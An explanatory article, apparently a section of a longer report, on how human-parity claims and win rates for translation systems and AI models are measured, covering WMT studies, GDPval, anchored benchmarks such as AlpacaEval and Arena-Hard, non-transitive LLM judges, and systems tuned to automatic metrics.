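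Toral and colleagues' results suggest that the raters' expertise matters too. Two of their raters were professional translators and three were bilingual researchers in language technology. On texts originally written in Chinese, the professionals rated the human translation 1.05 points above Microsoft's, while the researchers rated it 0.38 points above, which was not a significant difference. The professionals also agreed with one another more than the researchers did, with a kappa of 0.25 against 0.13, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But both kappas are low, and five raters are too few to establish that expertise matters.

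### How many texts does a parity claim need?

*Statistical Power and Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (Graham, Haddow and Koehn, 2020) found that Microsoft's ratings, excluding quality-control items, numbered about 1,629 per system but covered only 181 different translations, each rated nine times. Repeated ratings make a sentence's score more reliable, but they provide no information about how a system handles other sentences.

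Only 92 of the 181 items had sources that were originally in Chinese. On those, the human translation averaged 67.1 and Microsoft's top-rated system 64.3, which was not a significant difference. On the other 89, the system scored significantly higher than the human translation, 73.8 to 70.0.

Whether a sample of 92 is large enough depends on statistical power, the probability that a test will detect a real difference. Graham and colleagues' 2019 preprint gives the power of WMT's usual test for many sample sizes. The columns in the table below show how close the two translators are. In the middle column, for example, the better translator gets the lower score 44% of the time.

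| Different texts rated | Better one scores lower 40% of the time | 44% of the time | 47% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 44% | 19% | 8% |
| 110 | 73% | 34% | 12% |
| 385 | 99.8% | 82% | 30% |
| 1,485 | 100% | 100% | 81% |

The gap in the middle column is close to the one between the human translation and one of Microsoft's systems in the original data. With 110 texts, the test would detect a gap of that size about a third of the time. With 92, it would detect it less often, so researchers using Microsoft's definition would usually declare parity even though the human translators were better.

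Graham and colleagues also criticised Läubli, Sennrich and Volk for using only 55 documents (50 real and 5 planted to check the raters). But low statistical power mainly casts doubt on findings of no difference, and Läubli, Sennrich and Volk had found a significant preference.

The researchers then ran a larger evaluation with only Chinese originals, in which crowd workers rated each sentence within its article. Across about 900 different sentences per entry, the human translation scored 80.3 and Microsoft's system scored 76.5, a significant difference. When the workers instead gave one score to each of about 110 documents, the averages were 78.9 and 76.0, a difference that was not significant and would have counted as parity under Microsoft's definition.

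Crowd workers therefore detected the human translators' advantage when they had context and rated enough sentences. But quality control was essential, because half of the ratings came from workers who failed the checks.

### Professional annotators and the systems of 2020

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) provides the strongest evidence on the choice of judges. The researchers took ten leading entries, including human translations, from each of two tests at WMT 2020. Professional translators marked the errors under MQM, with three annotators per segment and the whole document in view. Crowd workers and a separate group of professionals rated the same translations on a scale from 0 to 6. The table shows how each group ranked the human translations and the system that did best under MQM.

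| Translation | WMT's raters | Crowd workers, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English: human A | not rated | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chinese to English: human B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Chinese to English: best system | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| English to German: human B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| English to German: human A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| English to German: human paraphrase | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
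| English to German: best system | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

WMT's crowd workers ranked one human translation, Human B, last of the nine Chinese-to-English entries they rated. They compared the entries with a reference translation and did not see the source text. Under MQM, which assigns penalty points for errors, both human translations did better than the best system, averaging 3.43 and 3.62 points per segment compared with its 5.03. In English-to-German, the ordinary human translations averaged 0.75 and 0.91, and the best system averaged 2.02.

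The two middle columns give the fairest test of expertise, because both groups used the same scale. The professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation, and the crowd workers did not. The professionals supplied three ratings per segment and the crowd only one, so noise may explain part of the difference. But WMT's English-to-German raters, a mix of researchers and translators, also ranked the paraphrase below machine output. Freitag and colleagues see the crowd's low ranking of the paraphrase as support for the earlier suspicion that raters prefer literal translations.

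In both language pairs, human translators lost more points than the machines for adding material that was not in the source, and in Chinese-to-English they also lost more for omissions. The machines lost far more points for mistranslation.

These rankings cover systems from 2020 and are out of date. In 2025, human references were in WMT's winning cluster for only 6 of 15 language pairs. The critics were right about Microsoft's 2018 system, but later systems have scored higher than many human references in evaluations that meet several of the critics' demands. For example, these evaluations use source texts originally written in the source language and show annotators the document.

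### How GDPval works

GDPval extends the comparison with people to a broad range of office work. Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each, they selected the mainly computer-based occupations with the highest total earnings. The resulting 44 occupations include software developers, lawyers and nurses.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience contributed 1,320 tasks, at least 30 per occupation. Each contributor wrote a request based on their own work, often with reference files, and supplied a finished deliverable, such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck. Other experts reviewed each task about five times on average. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours, though some take weeks. OpenAI has released 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and the published results come from these.

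To grade a task, another professional from the same occupation receives the request and the reference files, then ranks the unlabelled deliverables. Each model produced three outputs per task, and three people graded each output, which makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model.

OpenAI also offers an automated grader that runs on GPT-5. To measure its reliability, Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two verdicts $H_1$ and $H_2$ is then

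$$A = 1-|H_1-H_2|$$

so a tie and a win count as half in agreement. Two human graders agreed 70.8% of the time on average, and the automated grader agreed with a human 65.7% of the time.

The difference of five points is larger than it looks, because by this measure two graders who chose at random with the same mix of verdicts would agree at least 50% of the time. People were therefore at most 21 points above chance and the automated grader at most 16, or about three-quarters as far. The automated grader also agreed less with people about the output of OpenAI's stronger models, and Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models favour their own answers. It couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, in some cases because they required internet access. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human grading, so anyone comparing GDPval scores needs to know whether people or the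 automated grader produced them.

### The first results

OpenAI tested seven models in 2025, and newer models have since replaced them all. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with graders judging 47.6% of its deliverables as good as or better than the professional's. They preferred the professional's in the other 52.4%. Patwardhan and colleagues also write that models matched or outperformed experts in "just over half the tasks", which is inconsistent with the 47.6% unless the two statements count different things.

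The paper's separate cost analysis lists win rates for OpenAI's own models, ranging from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5. It defines a win as a deliverable that graders rated better than the human's and does not mention ties, so these figures may not be comparable with Claude's.

Claude did best on every type of deliverable except plain text, on which GPT-5 led but win rates were low overall. Claude's strength was appearance, such as slide layout, whereas GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Comparing results by file format doesn't isolate these skills, because different occupations produce different kinds of file. The models also had different tools. OpenAI ran Claude through Anthropic's consumer interface, which could create files, and gave its own models web search and a code interpreter.

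Another experiment shows how much presentation counted. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. When the researchers prompted GPT-5 to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting, the squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Clients care about presentation, but a higher win rate on GDPval doesn't necessarily mean better legal or financial reasoning.

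### Judges and context

GDPval already follows much of the advice that came out of the parity dispute. Its graders are professionals in the relevant field who see the complete deliverable and its source material and aren't told who produced the deliverable, a combination few preference benchmarks have.

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the blinding was imperfect. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. A grader who recognised AI work might have judged it more harshly or more generously.

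GDPval's sample also resembles Microsoft's, with nine verdicts on each of about 200 items. The 95% margin of error around 47.6% would be about 6.6 percentage points if the nine verdicts on a task were always the same, and about 2.2 if they were fully independent. The true margin is somewhere between, and it covers only chance in which tasks were drawn, not the possibility that the tasks differ from the occupation's ordinary work.

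One difference is that the requests are unusually complete. Graders rated 89% of the tasks as well specified, and the benchmark leaves out work that depends on unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or conversations with other people. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers shortened the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files.

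This is a version of the single-sentence problem. An evaluation of isolated sentences gave human translators no credit for using the rest of the article. Similarly, GDPval gives professionals no credit for working out what a client needs if the request already explains it. A professional would probably also do worse with a vague request, so the experiment doesn't show how much the gap would change.

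### What ties can hide

GDPval's headline figure counts a tie as a success for the model. Under that rule, Microsoft's 2018 system would score 48.0% for the adequacy of whole articles in Läubli, Sennrich and Volk's data, almost the same as Claude's 47.6% on GDPval. It would score 50.5% for fluency, although professionals preferred the human translation more than twice as often as the machine's.

If a tenth of Claude's comparisons were ties, it won 37.6% and lost 52.4%. The number of ties also depends on the graders. In a study by Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, four translators each judged the adequacy of 50 articles. One never called a tie and another called 15. If a benchmark replaces graders who call few ties with graders who call many, its models' scores can rise with no change in their work.

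### How bad are the losses?

A win rate counts a narrow loss the same as a large one. Suppose translator A beats translator B on 60 of 100 segments because B made one minor error in each, and loses the other 40 because A made one major error in each. A's win rate is 60%, but under MQM A has 200 penalty points and B has 60.

Patwardhan and colleagues examined how serious GPT-5's failures were by giving a sample of its losing deliverables to other experts from the same occupations. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". About 3% of all ratings were "catastrophic", a category for work that would cause harm, such as a wrong diagnosis. In another 23%, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better than the human's. The largest group, which made up most of the remaining ratings, was for work that was acceptable but weaker than the human's.

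GPT-5's listed win rate suggests that it lost about 61% of its comparisons. If so, about 18% of all its deliverables were unfit for use and just under 2% were catastrophic. We can't tell whether the professionals did better, because the experts used this scale only on GPT-5's losses. The 23% also doesn't show that GPT-5's win rate was too low, because the experts might have overturned just as many of its wins if they had reviewed those again too.

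The severity of failures affects how useful a model is, because someone has to find them. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the time saved when an expert tries GPT-5 once, reviews the result, and redoes the task if it isn't good enough. The work takes a person 404 minutes on average and the review takes 109. GPT-5 needs about 4.5 minutes, and the expert redoes 61% of the tasks. The speed-up is

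$$\frac{404}{4.5+109+0.61\times 404}\approx 1.12$$

GPT-5 alone is 90 times faster than the professional, but the combined process is only 12% faster. With GPT-4o, the combined process would be slower than working without AI. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer catches every bad result, and it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

### One deliverable and a professional's best work

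Each GDPval task has one human deliverable, produced by an experienced professional. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants, so the standard is probably above average for the occupation, but each deliverable is still one person's attempt. The choice of person can change the result. In Microsoft's test, two human translations of the same news differed by more than six points, and the machine tied with one and clearly beat the other.

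Beating one professional is much easier than beating the best of several. In a simple extension of the Bradley–Terry model to groups, a competitor's chance of coming first is its strength divided by the group's total strength. If every professional has strength 1 and an AI model has strength $s$, the AI model beats one professional with probability $s/(s+1)$ and comes first against $k$ of them with probability $s/(s+k)$.

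| Against one professional | Against the best of three | Against the best of five |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 17% |
| 70% | 44% | 32% |
| 80% | 57% | 44% |
| 90% | 75% | 64% |

A model that beats one professional 70% of the time would thus produce the best work in a group with five professionals about a third of the time. The table is based on the assumption that results vary only because the quality of the work varies. Some of the variation in GDPval comes from graders who disagree about the same work, so the real drop from 70% would probably be smaller.

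The comparison can also favour the model. In one of OpenAI's experiments, GPT-5 attempted each task four times and a GPT-5 judge chose the best attempt to submit. A company can do this cheaply, so it is a reasonable way to measure what the technology can deliver. But it compares the best of four attempts with a person's only attempt, and a professional who could also choose among several drafts, or have a colleague review the work, would be harder to beat.

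## How does the choice of opponent change a win rate?

A win rate measures how often a model beats a particular opponent, so it changes when the opponent changes. The order of the models can change too, and they become harder to tell apart when the opponent is much weaker or stronger than all of them. Long before preference benchmarks existed, WMT ranked translation systems by how often they beat one another, so those rankings also depended on the opponents.

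### Relative ranking at WMT

In WMT's relative ranking, an annotator saw a source sentence, a reference and five translations, and ranked the five from best to worst, with ties allowed. Each ranking gave ten pairwise comparisons. A system's official score was the share of its comparisons that it won or tied. WMT drew the five translations at random from all the entries, so systems faced different opponents. It also entered the human reference as another system, to catch annotators who clicked at random.

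*A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation* (Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues, 2011) re-examined the 2010 results, mainly for English-to-Czech, where two systems swapped places in the ranking depending on how ties were counted. The last column below can be calculated from the other two.

| System | Won or tied | Won | Won, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| CU-Bojar | 65.6% | 45.0% | 56.7% |
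| PC-Trans | 62.1% | 49.4% | 56.6% |

CU-Bojar tied about 21% of its comparisons and PC-Trans about 13%. PC-Trans was a commercial system built on different resources from its rivals', and Bojar and colleagues suggest that this made its translations less similar to the others and so less likely to tie. Under the official rule, a system could gain from competing against similar systems. The researchers recommended dropping ties, which in this case gives the two systems almost identical scores.

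A system could also beat a rival in direct comparisons and still finish below it. CU-Tecto won 37 of its 81 comparisons with CU-Bojar and lost 29, but its official score was 60.1% against CU-Bojar's 65.6%. Chance may explain the mismatch. When six people rejudged the 63 sentences behind those comparisons, they preferred CU-Bojar 125 times and CU-Tecto 118 times, and all six gave the same verdict on only 24% of the sentences.

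The human reference was the hardest opponent, winning or tying 96% of its comparisons in English-to-Czech. Bojar and colleagues checked whether systems that met it more often scored lower. The correlation was −0.43 for English-to-German, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance with 18 systems, and only −0.11 over all language pairs. Each English-to-German system was judged in sets of five, and the reference was one of its four opponents in roughly 19% to 26% of them. The share of comparisons against the reference therefore differed by less than two percentage points between the luckiest and unluckiest systems. That would lower the unluckiest system's score by about one point, enough only to reorder systems with nearly equal scores.

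Any strong opponent can have this effect. *Putting Human Assessments of Machine Translation Systems in Order* (Lopez, 2012) shows this with four imaginary systems. A always beats the other three, B always beats C and D, and C always beats D. B happens to meet A three times and C and D once each, so it wins two of its five comparisons. C meets A and B once each and D twice, so it wins two of its four. The official rule therefore ranks C above B, although B is better.

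Lopez then took 25 ranking tasks from 2010 and 2011 and searched each for the order of systems that contradicted the fewest human preferences. In 16 of the tasks, no order could agree with all the pairwise results, because they included cycles in which one system beat a second, the second beat a third, and the third beat the first. Over all 25 tasks, Lopez's rankings contradicted 396 preferences, compared with 979 under the rule that Bojar and colleagues recommended and 1,140 under WMT's official rule.

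Lopez's method was bound to win that comparison, because it minimises the number being compared. He acknowledges that no true ranking exists to test it against. Many of the circles may also be noise. The hardest task to order, French-to-English in 2010, had only about 28 comparisons per pair of systems, and none of the results that Lopez's ranking contradicted was decided by more than six votes. The English-to-Czech task of 2011 is a more convincing case, since it had over 300 comparisons per pair. One system, CU-Mareček, beat every other system head to head, yet the official rule placed it third.

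### One opponent for every model

An anchored benchmark compares every model with the same opponent on the same prompts, so no model benefits from drawing an easier opponent or easier prompts. AlpacaEval currently uses GPT-4 Turbo as its anchor, with 805 instructions from five earlier collections. It shows the judge the two answers in random order and gives each side half a win if they are identical.

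Arena-Hard began with 500 prompts, mostly technical problems from Chatbot Arena's users. Its developers at Arena chose GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4, as a "strong baseline model". Version 2.0 has 750 prompts: 500 hard questions in areas such as software and mathematics, and 250 creative writing tasks. The baseline for the hard prompts appears to be OpenAI's o3-mini, which scores exactly 50.0 with no margin of error in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). The judge chooses among five verdicts, from a clear win for one answer to a clear win for the other. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reproduces the default instructions, which tell the judge to write its own answer first and then compare both candidates with it.

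Evaluations use an anchor mainly because it reduces the number of judgments needed. Comparing 22 models with one another on 750 prompts takes 173,250 judgments, while comparing 21 of them with the remaining one, the anchor, takes 15,750. Adding another model takes 16,500 more judgments if it is compared with every existing model, but only 750 if it is compared with just the anchor.

### How a distant opponent compresses win rates

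The Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds of winning equal the ratio of the two contestants' strengths, shows what an anchor does to the gaps between models. It is convenient to work with the logarithm of strength. If a model has log-strength $s$ and the anchor has log-strength $a$, the model's expected win rate is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s-a)}}$$

This curve is steepest at 50%, where the two are equal, and flattens towards 0% and 100%. Its slope is $p(1-p)$, so a small improvement raises a 50% win rate by over five times as much as a 95% win rate.

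A flatter curve also means that a benchmark needs more prompts. To separate two models with win rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, using a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each model needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

independent comparisons with the anchor. The table applies this to two models that are 0.5 apart in log-strength.

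| Anchor | Weaker model's win rate | Stronger model's win rate | Comparisons needed per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the weaker model | 50.0% | 62.2% | 250 |
| 1 unit below it | 73.1% | 81.8% | 360 |
| 2 units below it | 88.1% | 92.4% | 730 |
| 3 units below it | 95.3% | 97.1% | 1,760 |

Win rates vary less by chance near 100%, but the gap between the models' win rates shrinks faster than this noise does. AlpacaEval's 805 instructions and Arena-Hard's 750 prompts would be enough to tell the models apart with an anchor two units weaker, but not three. An anchor that is too strong causes the same problem by pushing win rates toward 0%.

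These figures assume that each model answers its own random sample of prompts. In a real benchmark both models answer the same prompts, so the effect of a prompt's difficulty can cancel out, and fewer judgments may be enough. Even so, an anchor is an inefficient way to compare just two models. Judging them directly against each other would detect the same gap with about 130 judgments in total, while even a well-matched anchor needs about 500 across both models.

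By late 2024, GPT-4-0314 was becoming much weaker than the top models compared against it. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, a collection of results for 72 models, OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest average score against it, at 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. If we treat that score as a win rate, GPT-4-0314 was 1.3 units weaker than o1-mini, and distinguishing o1-mini from a model half a unit better would take about 440 comparisons. The 500 prompts are enough for this, but they leave little margin if models improve further.

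### Twenty-two anchors compared

Compression makes it easier for chance to reverse the order of two models, though it doesn't reverse the order by itself. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how often such reversals happen in practice. They had five judge models compare all 231 pairs of 22 models on Arena-Hard v2.0, 866,250 comparisons in total. For each judge, they fitted a Bradley–Terry ranking to all the pairs, then checked how closely the ranking from each single anchor matched it.

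| Judge | Tau, best anchor | Tau, o3 as anchor | Pairs reversed, best anchor | Pairs reversed, o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 0.957 | 0.818 | 5 | 21 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.965 | 0.801 | 4 | 23 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.965 | 0.818 | 4 | 21 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.957 | 0.766 | 5 | 27 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.948 | 0.662 | 6 | 39 |

Mid-ranked models generally made the best anchors, and those near the top or bottom made the worst. OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22 models in DeepSeek-v3's ranking, was the worst anchor with every judge. The pattern was less consistent among low-ranked models than among high-ranked ones. Llama 4 Maverick, a low-ranked model, was a poor anchor with DeepSeek-v3 as judge (0.827) but better than average with GPT-OSS 120B (0.922).

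With DeepSeek-v3 as judge, o3 defeated all its opponents on about 500 of the 750 prompts. A plain win rate counts every loss the same, so only the other 250 or so prompts could affect how those opponents ranked.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if the two models receive different verdicts against the anchor, even if one loses narrowly and the other clearly. With o3 as the anchor, 45.5% of comparisons were informative, compared with 61.1% for o3-mini, the highest rate among the 22 anchors. Anchors with more informative comparisons generally produced rankings closer to the one from all pairs ($R^2$ = 0.59).

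No anchor can avoid this waste entirely. Suppose ten models always beat the anchor and ten always lose to it. Their results against the anchor separate the 100 pairs that have one model from each group, but not the 90 pairs within the groups. Real benchmarks separate more pairs because models win on different prompts and the judge can record how much a model wins by.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also calculated how many prompts a benchmark needs. If the better of two models wins on 55% of the informative prompts, meaning those that separate the two models, a one-sided test with 80% power needs 617 informative prompts to detect the difference. To get that many, the benchmark would need about 1,010 prompts in total with the most informative anchor and about 1,370 with o3. A test that uses the size of each win would need 930 with a typical anchor, still more than Arena-Hard has. If the better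 model won 60% of the time, 250 to 340 prompts would be enough, so Arena-Hard can separate models that differ clearly but not close rivals.

The researchers conclude that choosing an anchor matters about as much as choosing a judge. Depending on the judge, the best and worst anchors differed by 0.18 to 0.31 in their tau with Chatbot Arena, while the best and worst judges differed by 0.18. That comparison overstates the anchor's importance, because the best and worst of 22 anchors will usually be further apart than the best and worst of five judges. Developers can rule out the worst anchors with a small pilot. In trials with only ten prompts and eight or more models, the estimated share of informative comparisons correlated above 0.91 with the share on the full benchmark.

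The results support Arena-Hard's choice of o3-mini for the hard prompts but are less favorable to AlpacaEval's choice of anchor. In a smaller test with 11 models on AlpacaEval's instructions, mid-ranked anchors such as Mixtral 8x22B reversed only one of the 55 pairs. GPT-4 Turbo Preview, apparently the anchor in AlpacaEval 2.0, reversed six, and only the very weak Falcon 40B did worse, with 11. An anchor's value depends on the models it is compared with, so a good anchor doesn't stay good. As models improve, it falls below the middle of the field.

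### Preferences that run in circles

More prompts can reduce random error, but an anchored ranking also relies on transitivity. If a judge prefers A to the anchor and the anchor to B, it should prefer A to B. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 20 models on AlpacaEval's instructions. The judges, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, saw each pair of answers in both orders.

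GPT-4 Turbo's preferences among three models violated transitivity on 4.0% of instructions when the models differed widely in quality, and on 8.5% when they were close. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge, the rate was between 21% and 23% regardless of the gap in quality. Much of this inconsistency came from position bias. For over 96% of instructions, at least one of GPT-3.5 Turbo's three preferences changed when the answers swapped places.

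Position bias wasn't the only cause, because GPT-4 Turbo's preferences sometimes ran in a circle even when the order of the answers made no difference. Xu and colleagues suspect that the judge weighs several criteria at once. Suppose it prefers whichever answer is better on two of three qualities:

| Quality | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Completeness | B | C | A |
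| Brevity | C | A | B |

A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and completeness, and C beats A on completeness and brevity. Each verdict is reasonable, but together they don't produce a consistent ranking. If C is the anchor, B wins and A loses, so B ranks above A, even though the judge prefers A to B in a direct comparison.

When Xu and colleagues averaged win rates over all the instructions, no three models formed a circle, but smaller inconsistencies remained. GPT-4 Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. Under the Bradley–Terry model, GPT-4 Turbo should also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%.

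When the researchers used each of the 20 models in turn as the anchor, only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all 20 rankings. This is a strict test, because a single swap in one ranking disqualifies two models. The figure also doesn't distinguish intransitive preferences from noise between closely matched models. On average, any two of the rankings gave the same rank to 61% of the models.

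Comparing every pair of models and fitting a Bradley–Terry model brought the ranking somewhat closer to Chatbot Arena's. With corrections for length, tau rose from 0.821 to 0.863, reducing the number of reversed pairs from 17 to 13 out of 190. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found almost no gain with their newer models, so the benefit over a decent anchor seems modest.

Xu and colleagues also propose a shorter tournament that works like a binary search. A new model is first compared with one near the middle of the ranking, then with a stronger one if it wins or a weaker one if it loses. Placing a model among 20 others takes about five opponents instead of 20, and the resulting rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena almost as well as the full tournament's. Changing the judge's instructions was less effective. Asking it to reason step by step reduced position bias but made circular preferences more common,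 and allowing it to declare ties increased both.

An anchor that is much weaker on some kinds of prompt than on others can change the ranking of models, even if the judge is perfectly consistent. The Bradley–Terry model can't represent this because it gives each contestant a single strength across all kinds of prompt.

### When most models beat the human

The same pattern holds when the anchor is human work. When professionals beat every system, their work separates the systems poorly, for the same reason that o3 did. It is most informative when about half the models beat it, and becomes less informative as more of them do. At WMT in 2025, the English-to-Russian reference ranked between ninth and eleventh, so it might have made a better anchor than in earlier years, when the reference was the best translation. GDPval's professionals were also well matched with the strongest models of 2025,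 the best of which won or tied 47.6% of comparisons.

A half-unit gap between two models is harder to detect when the first already beats the professional 95% of the time. If GDPval's nine verdicts per task were fully independent, its 1,980 verdicts on each model would be just enough to detect a gap of that size. If the nine always agreed, they would amount to only 220 comparisons, and the second model would have to win about 99.5% of the time to be reliably distinguished from the first. Near 50%, the same 220 comparisons could detect a rise to 63%.

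Grader errors make this worse. If a grader picks the wrong winner in 10% of comparisons, however unequal the two deliverables are, no model can score above 90%. Win rates of 95.3% and 97.1% become 86.2% and 87.7%, and separating the two models would take about 8,500 comparisons each instead of 1,760. When the opponent is about as strong as the models, the same error rate raises the number only from 250 to 400.

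GDPval's scores might approach their ceiling more slowly than the formula implies, because different professionals produced the deliverables. Models could soon beat the weaker deliverables almost every time and still lose often to the best. The ranking of models would then depend mostly on the tasks with the strongest human work, whatever occupations those tasks came from.

A 95% win rate against professionals would still show that a model's work is usually better than a professional's, but it would be a poor way to compare two such models.

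### Replacing the opponent

Patwardhan and colleagues list the lack of an "upper limit" as an advantage of GDPval. They now compare models with a human expert, but say they could replace that baseline with increasingly strong models and keep evaluating. Any single win rate is capped at 100% or lower, but they argue that the benchmark can start again with a harder opponent. The Bradley–Terry model supports this. If the new baseline beats the old one 90% of the time, a model that also beats the old one 90% of the time would be expected to beat the new one 50% of the time.

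| Win rate against the old anchor | Expected win rate against the new anchor |
|---|---|
| 60% | 14% |
| 80% | 31% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 95% | 68% |
| 97% | 78% |

The gap between the two best models has grown from 2 points to 10, so the benchmark can separate them again. But every score has fallen, and a chart that joined the old scores to the new ones would show a collapse even though no model has changed. The new scores also measure something different, since a 68% win rate against another model doesn't directly show how a model compares with professionals.

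Dividing each model's odds against the old anchor by the new anchor's odds against it converts old scores to the new scale, as in the table. The accuracy of the conversion depends on how precisely the win rate between the two anchors was measured. If the 90% came from 220 independent comparisons, the 95% confidence interval would be about 86% to 94%, and a model that had scored 95% against the old anchor could convert to anything from 55% to 76%. An error in the 90% would shift all the converted scores in the same direction, so the old models would keep their order but might look much better or worse beside the new ones. The longer developers wait to change anchors, the less certain the conversion becomes, because a new anchor that almost never loses to the old one is hard to place precisely on the old scale. The conversion also assumes transitivity, and in the example from Xu and colleagues,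 a prediction through just one intermediate model was 4 points off.

These errors would add up over several replacements. If other parts of the benchmark change at the same time, old and new scores can't be compared unless someone reruns the old models. Arena-Hard's second version added creative writing and changed the anchor, so a score of 60% in one version has no fixed equivalent in the other. Keeping the same anchor doesn't solve the problem either. According to *What is AlpacaEval?*, a guide from the software company Klu, AlpacaEval's official leaderboard had not been updated since December 2024 and listed none of the leading models of 2025 or 2026.

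Chatbot Arena keeps its scores comparable without a common opponent. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes fixing the scale by setting one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, to a rating of 1,114 each time the site's operators recalculate the ratings. New models don't all have to face Mixtral, because chains of close contests through other opponents connect them to the older models. This avoids the flat part of the win-rate curve and any sudden change of scale. The meaning of a rating can still change, because voters' preferences and questions change, and a model's rating can move even if the model doesn't change.

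## What happens once systems are tuned to the scorer?

A metric that agrees well with human judgments can stop doing so once developers tune their systems to it. Tuning rewards anything that raises the score, whether it improves the output or exploits the metric's errors, so scores tend to rise faster than quality. Correlations with human judgments also fall when systems are close in quality, even without tuning.

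### From tuning on BLEU to choosing among candidates

Translation developers have tuned systems to BLEU since its early years. Statistical systems of the 2000s combined several component scores, such as sentence fluency and phrase probability, and developers searched for the weights that gave the highest BLEU on a practice set. Neural systems learn to predict a reference one word at a time, but BLEU applies only to finished text. Some researchers therefore trained them on BLEU with reinforcement learning, in which the system produces a translation, receives its BLEU score as a reward, and becomes more likely to produce translations that score well. *RIVAL* (2025) cites examples from 2016 and 2018.

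Developers can also raise a score without retraining the model, by sampling many translations of each text and submitting the one that scores best. With a reference-free metric, this is simple reranking. Other metrics need a reference, which a system doesn't have while it is translating. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding gets around this by using the candidates as references for one another:

1. Sample a set of candidate translations.
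2. Score each candidate with the metric, using each of the others in turn as the reference.
3. Average each candidate's scores.
4. Submit the candidate with the highest average.

The scores in this example are invented.

| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: The talks broke down on Sunday | – | 90 | 70 | 40 | 66.7 |
| B: The talks collapsed on Sunday | 90 | – | 78 | 42 | 70.0 |
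| C: Negotiations collapsed on Sunday | 70 | 78 | – | 36 | 61.3 |
| D: The talks will resume on Sunday | 40 | 42 | 36 | – | 39.3 |

MBR picks B, which is closest to the rest, over D, which has a different meaning. It would do this even if D were the only correct translation.

Some developers now use an LLM judge to choose among a system's candidate translations. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model translated each document eight times, with each version after the first meant to improve on the one before. Gemini 3.5 Flash then compared all 28 pairs in both orders, and the team kept the version with the best record. The researchers tested this judge on sets of eight translations that people had rated at WMT 2025. It picked the best one 20% of the time in Chinese and 36% in Russian, compared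 with 12.5% for a random choice. The learned metric with the highest rank correlation picked the best one 14% of the time in Chinese. Some of those translations came from systems that developers had already tuned to such metrics, which may partly explain the metrics' poor results.

### Automatic winners at WMT

WMT's organisers scored the entries automatically before people rated them, so the results show how far tuned scores can depart from human ratings. In 2024, Unbabel-Tower70B, whose developers had used MBR with COMET, came first in the automatic ranking for all 11 language pairs. The organisers had averaged two metrics of different designs, MetricX and CometKiwi, to limit bias, but CometKiwi belongs to the same family as COMET.

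In 2025, Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on automatic scores in every language pair that humans also evaluated, except English-to-Bhojpuri. The table compares the two systems' human scores, out of 100, with those of the best machine system. Ranks include the human translation where there was one.

| Language pair | Automatic winner | Its human score | Best system's human score | Winner's human rank |
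|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Czech, 2024 | Tower | 91.6 | 91.6 | 2 of 16 |
| English to Spanish, 2024 | Tower | 88.9 | 93.4 | 5–9 of 14 |
| English to Japanese, 2024 | Tower | 89.7 | 91.1 | 7 of 13 |
| English to Italian, 2025 | Shy-hunyuan | 78.7 | 79.4 | 1–4 of 18 |
| English to Japanese, 2025 | Shy-hunyuan | 79.9 | 85.8 | 8–12 of 19 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic, 2025 | Shy-hunyuan | 3.2 | 77.0 | 11–16 of 19 |

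Both were good systems whose automatic scores exaggerated their lead. Leaving aside human references, Kocmi and colleagues placed Tower in the winning cluster for 8 of the 11 language pairs in 2024, more than any other participant's system. Tower came seventh in Japanese, but it was only 1.4 points behind the best system.

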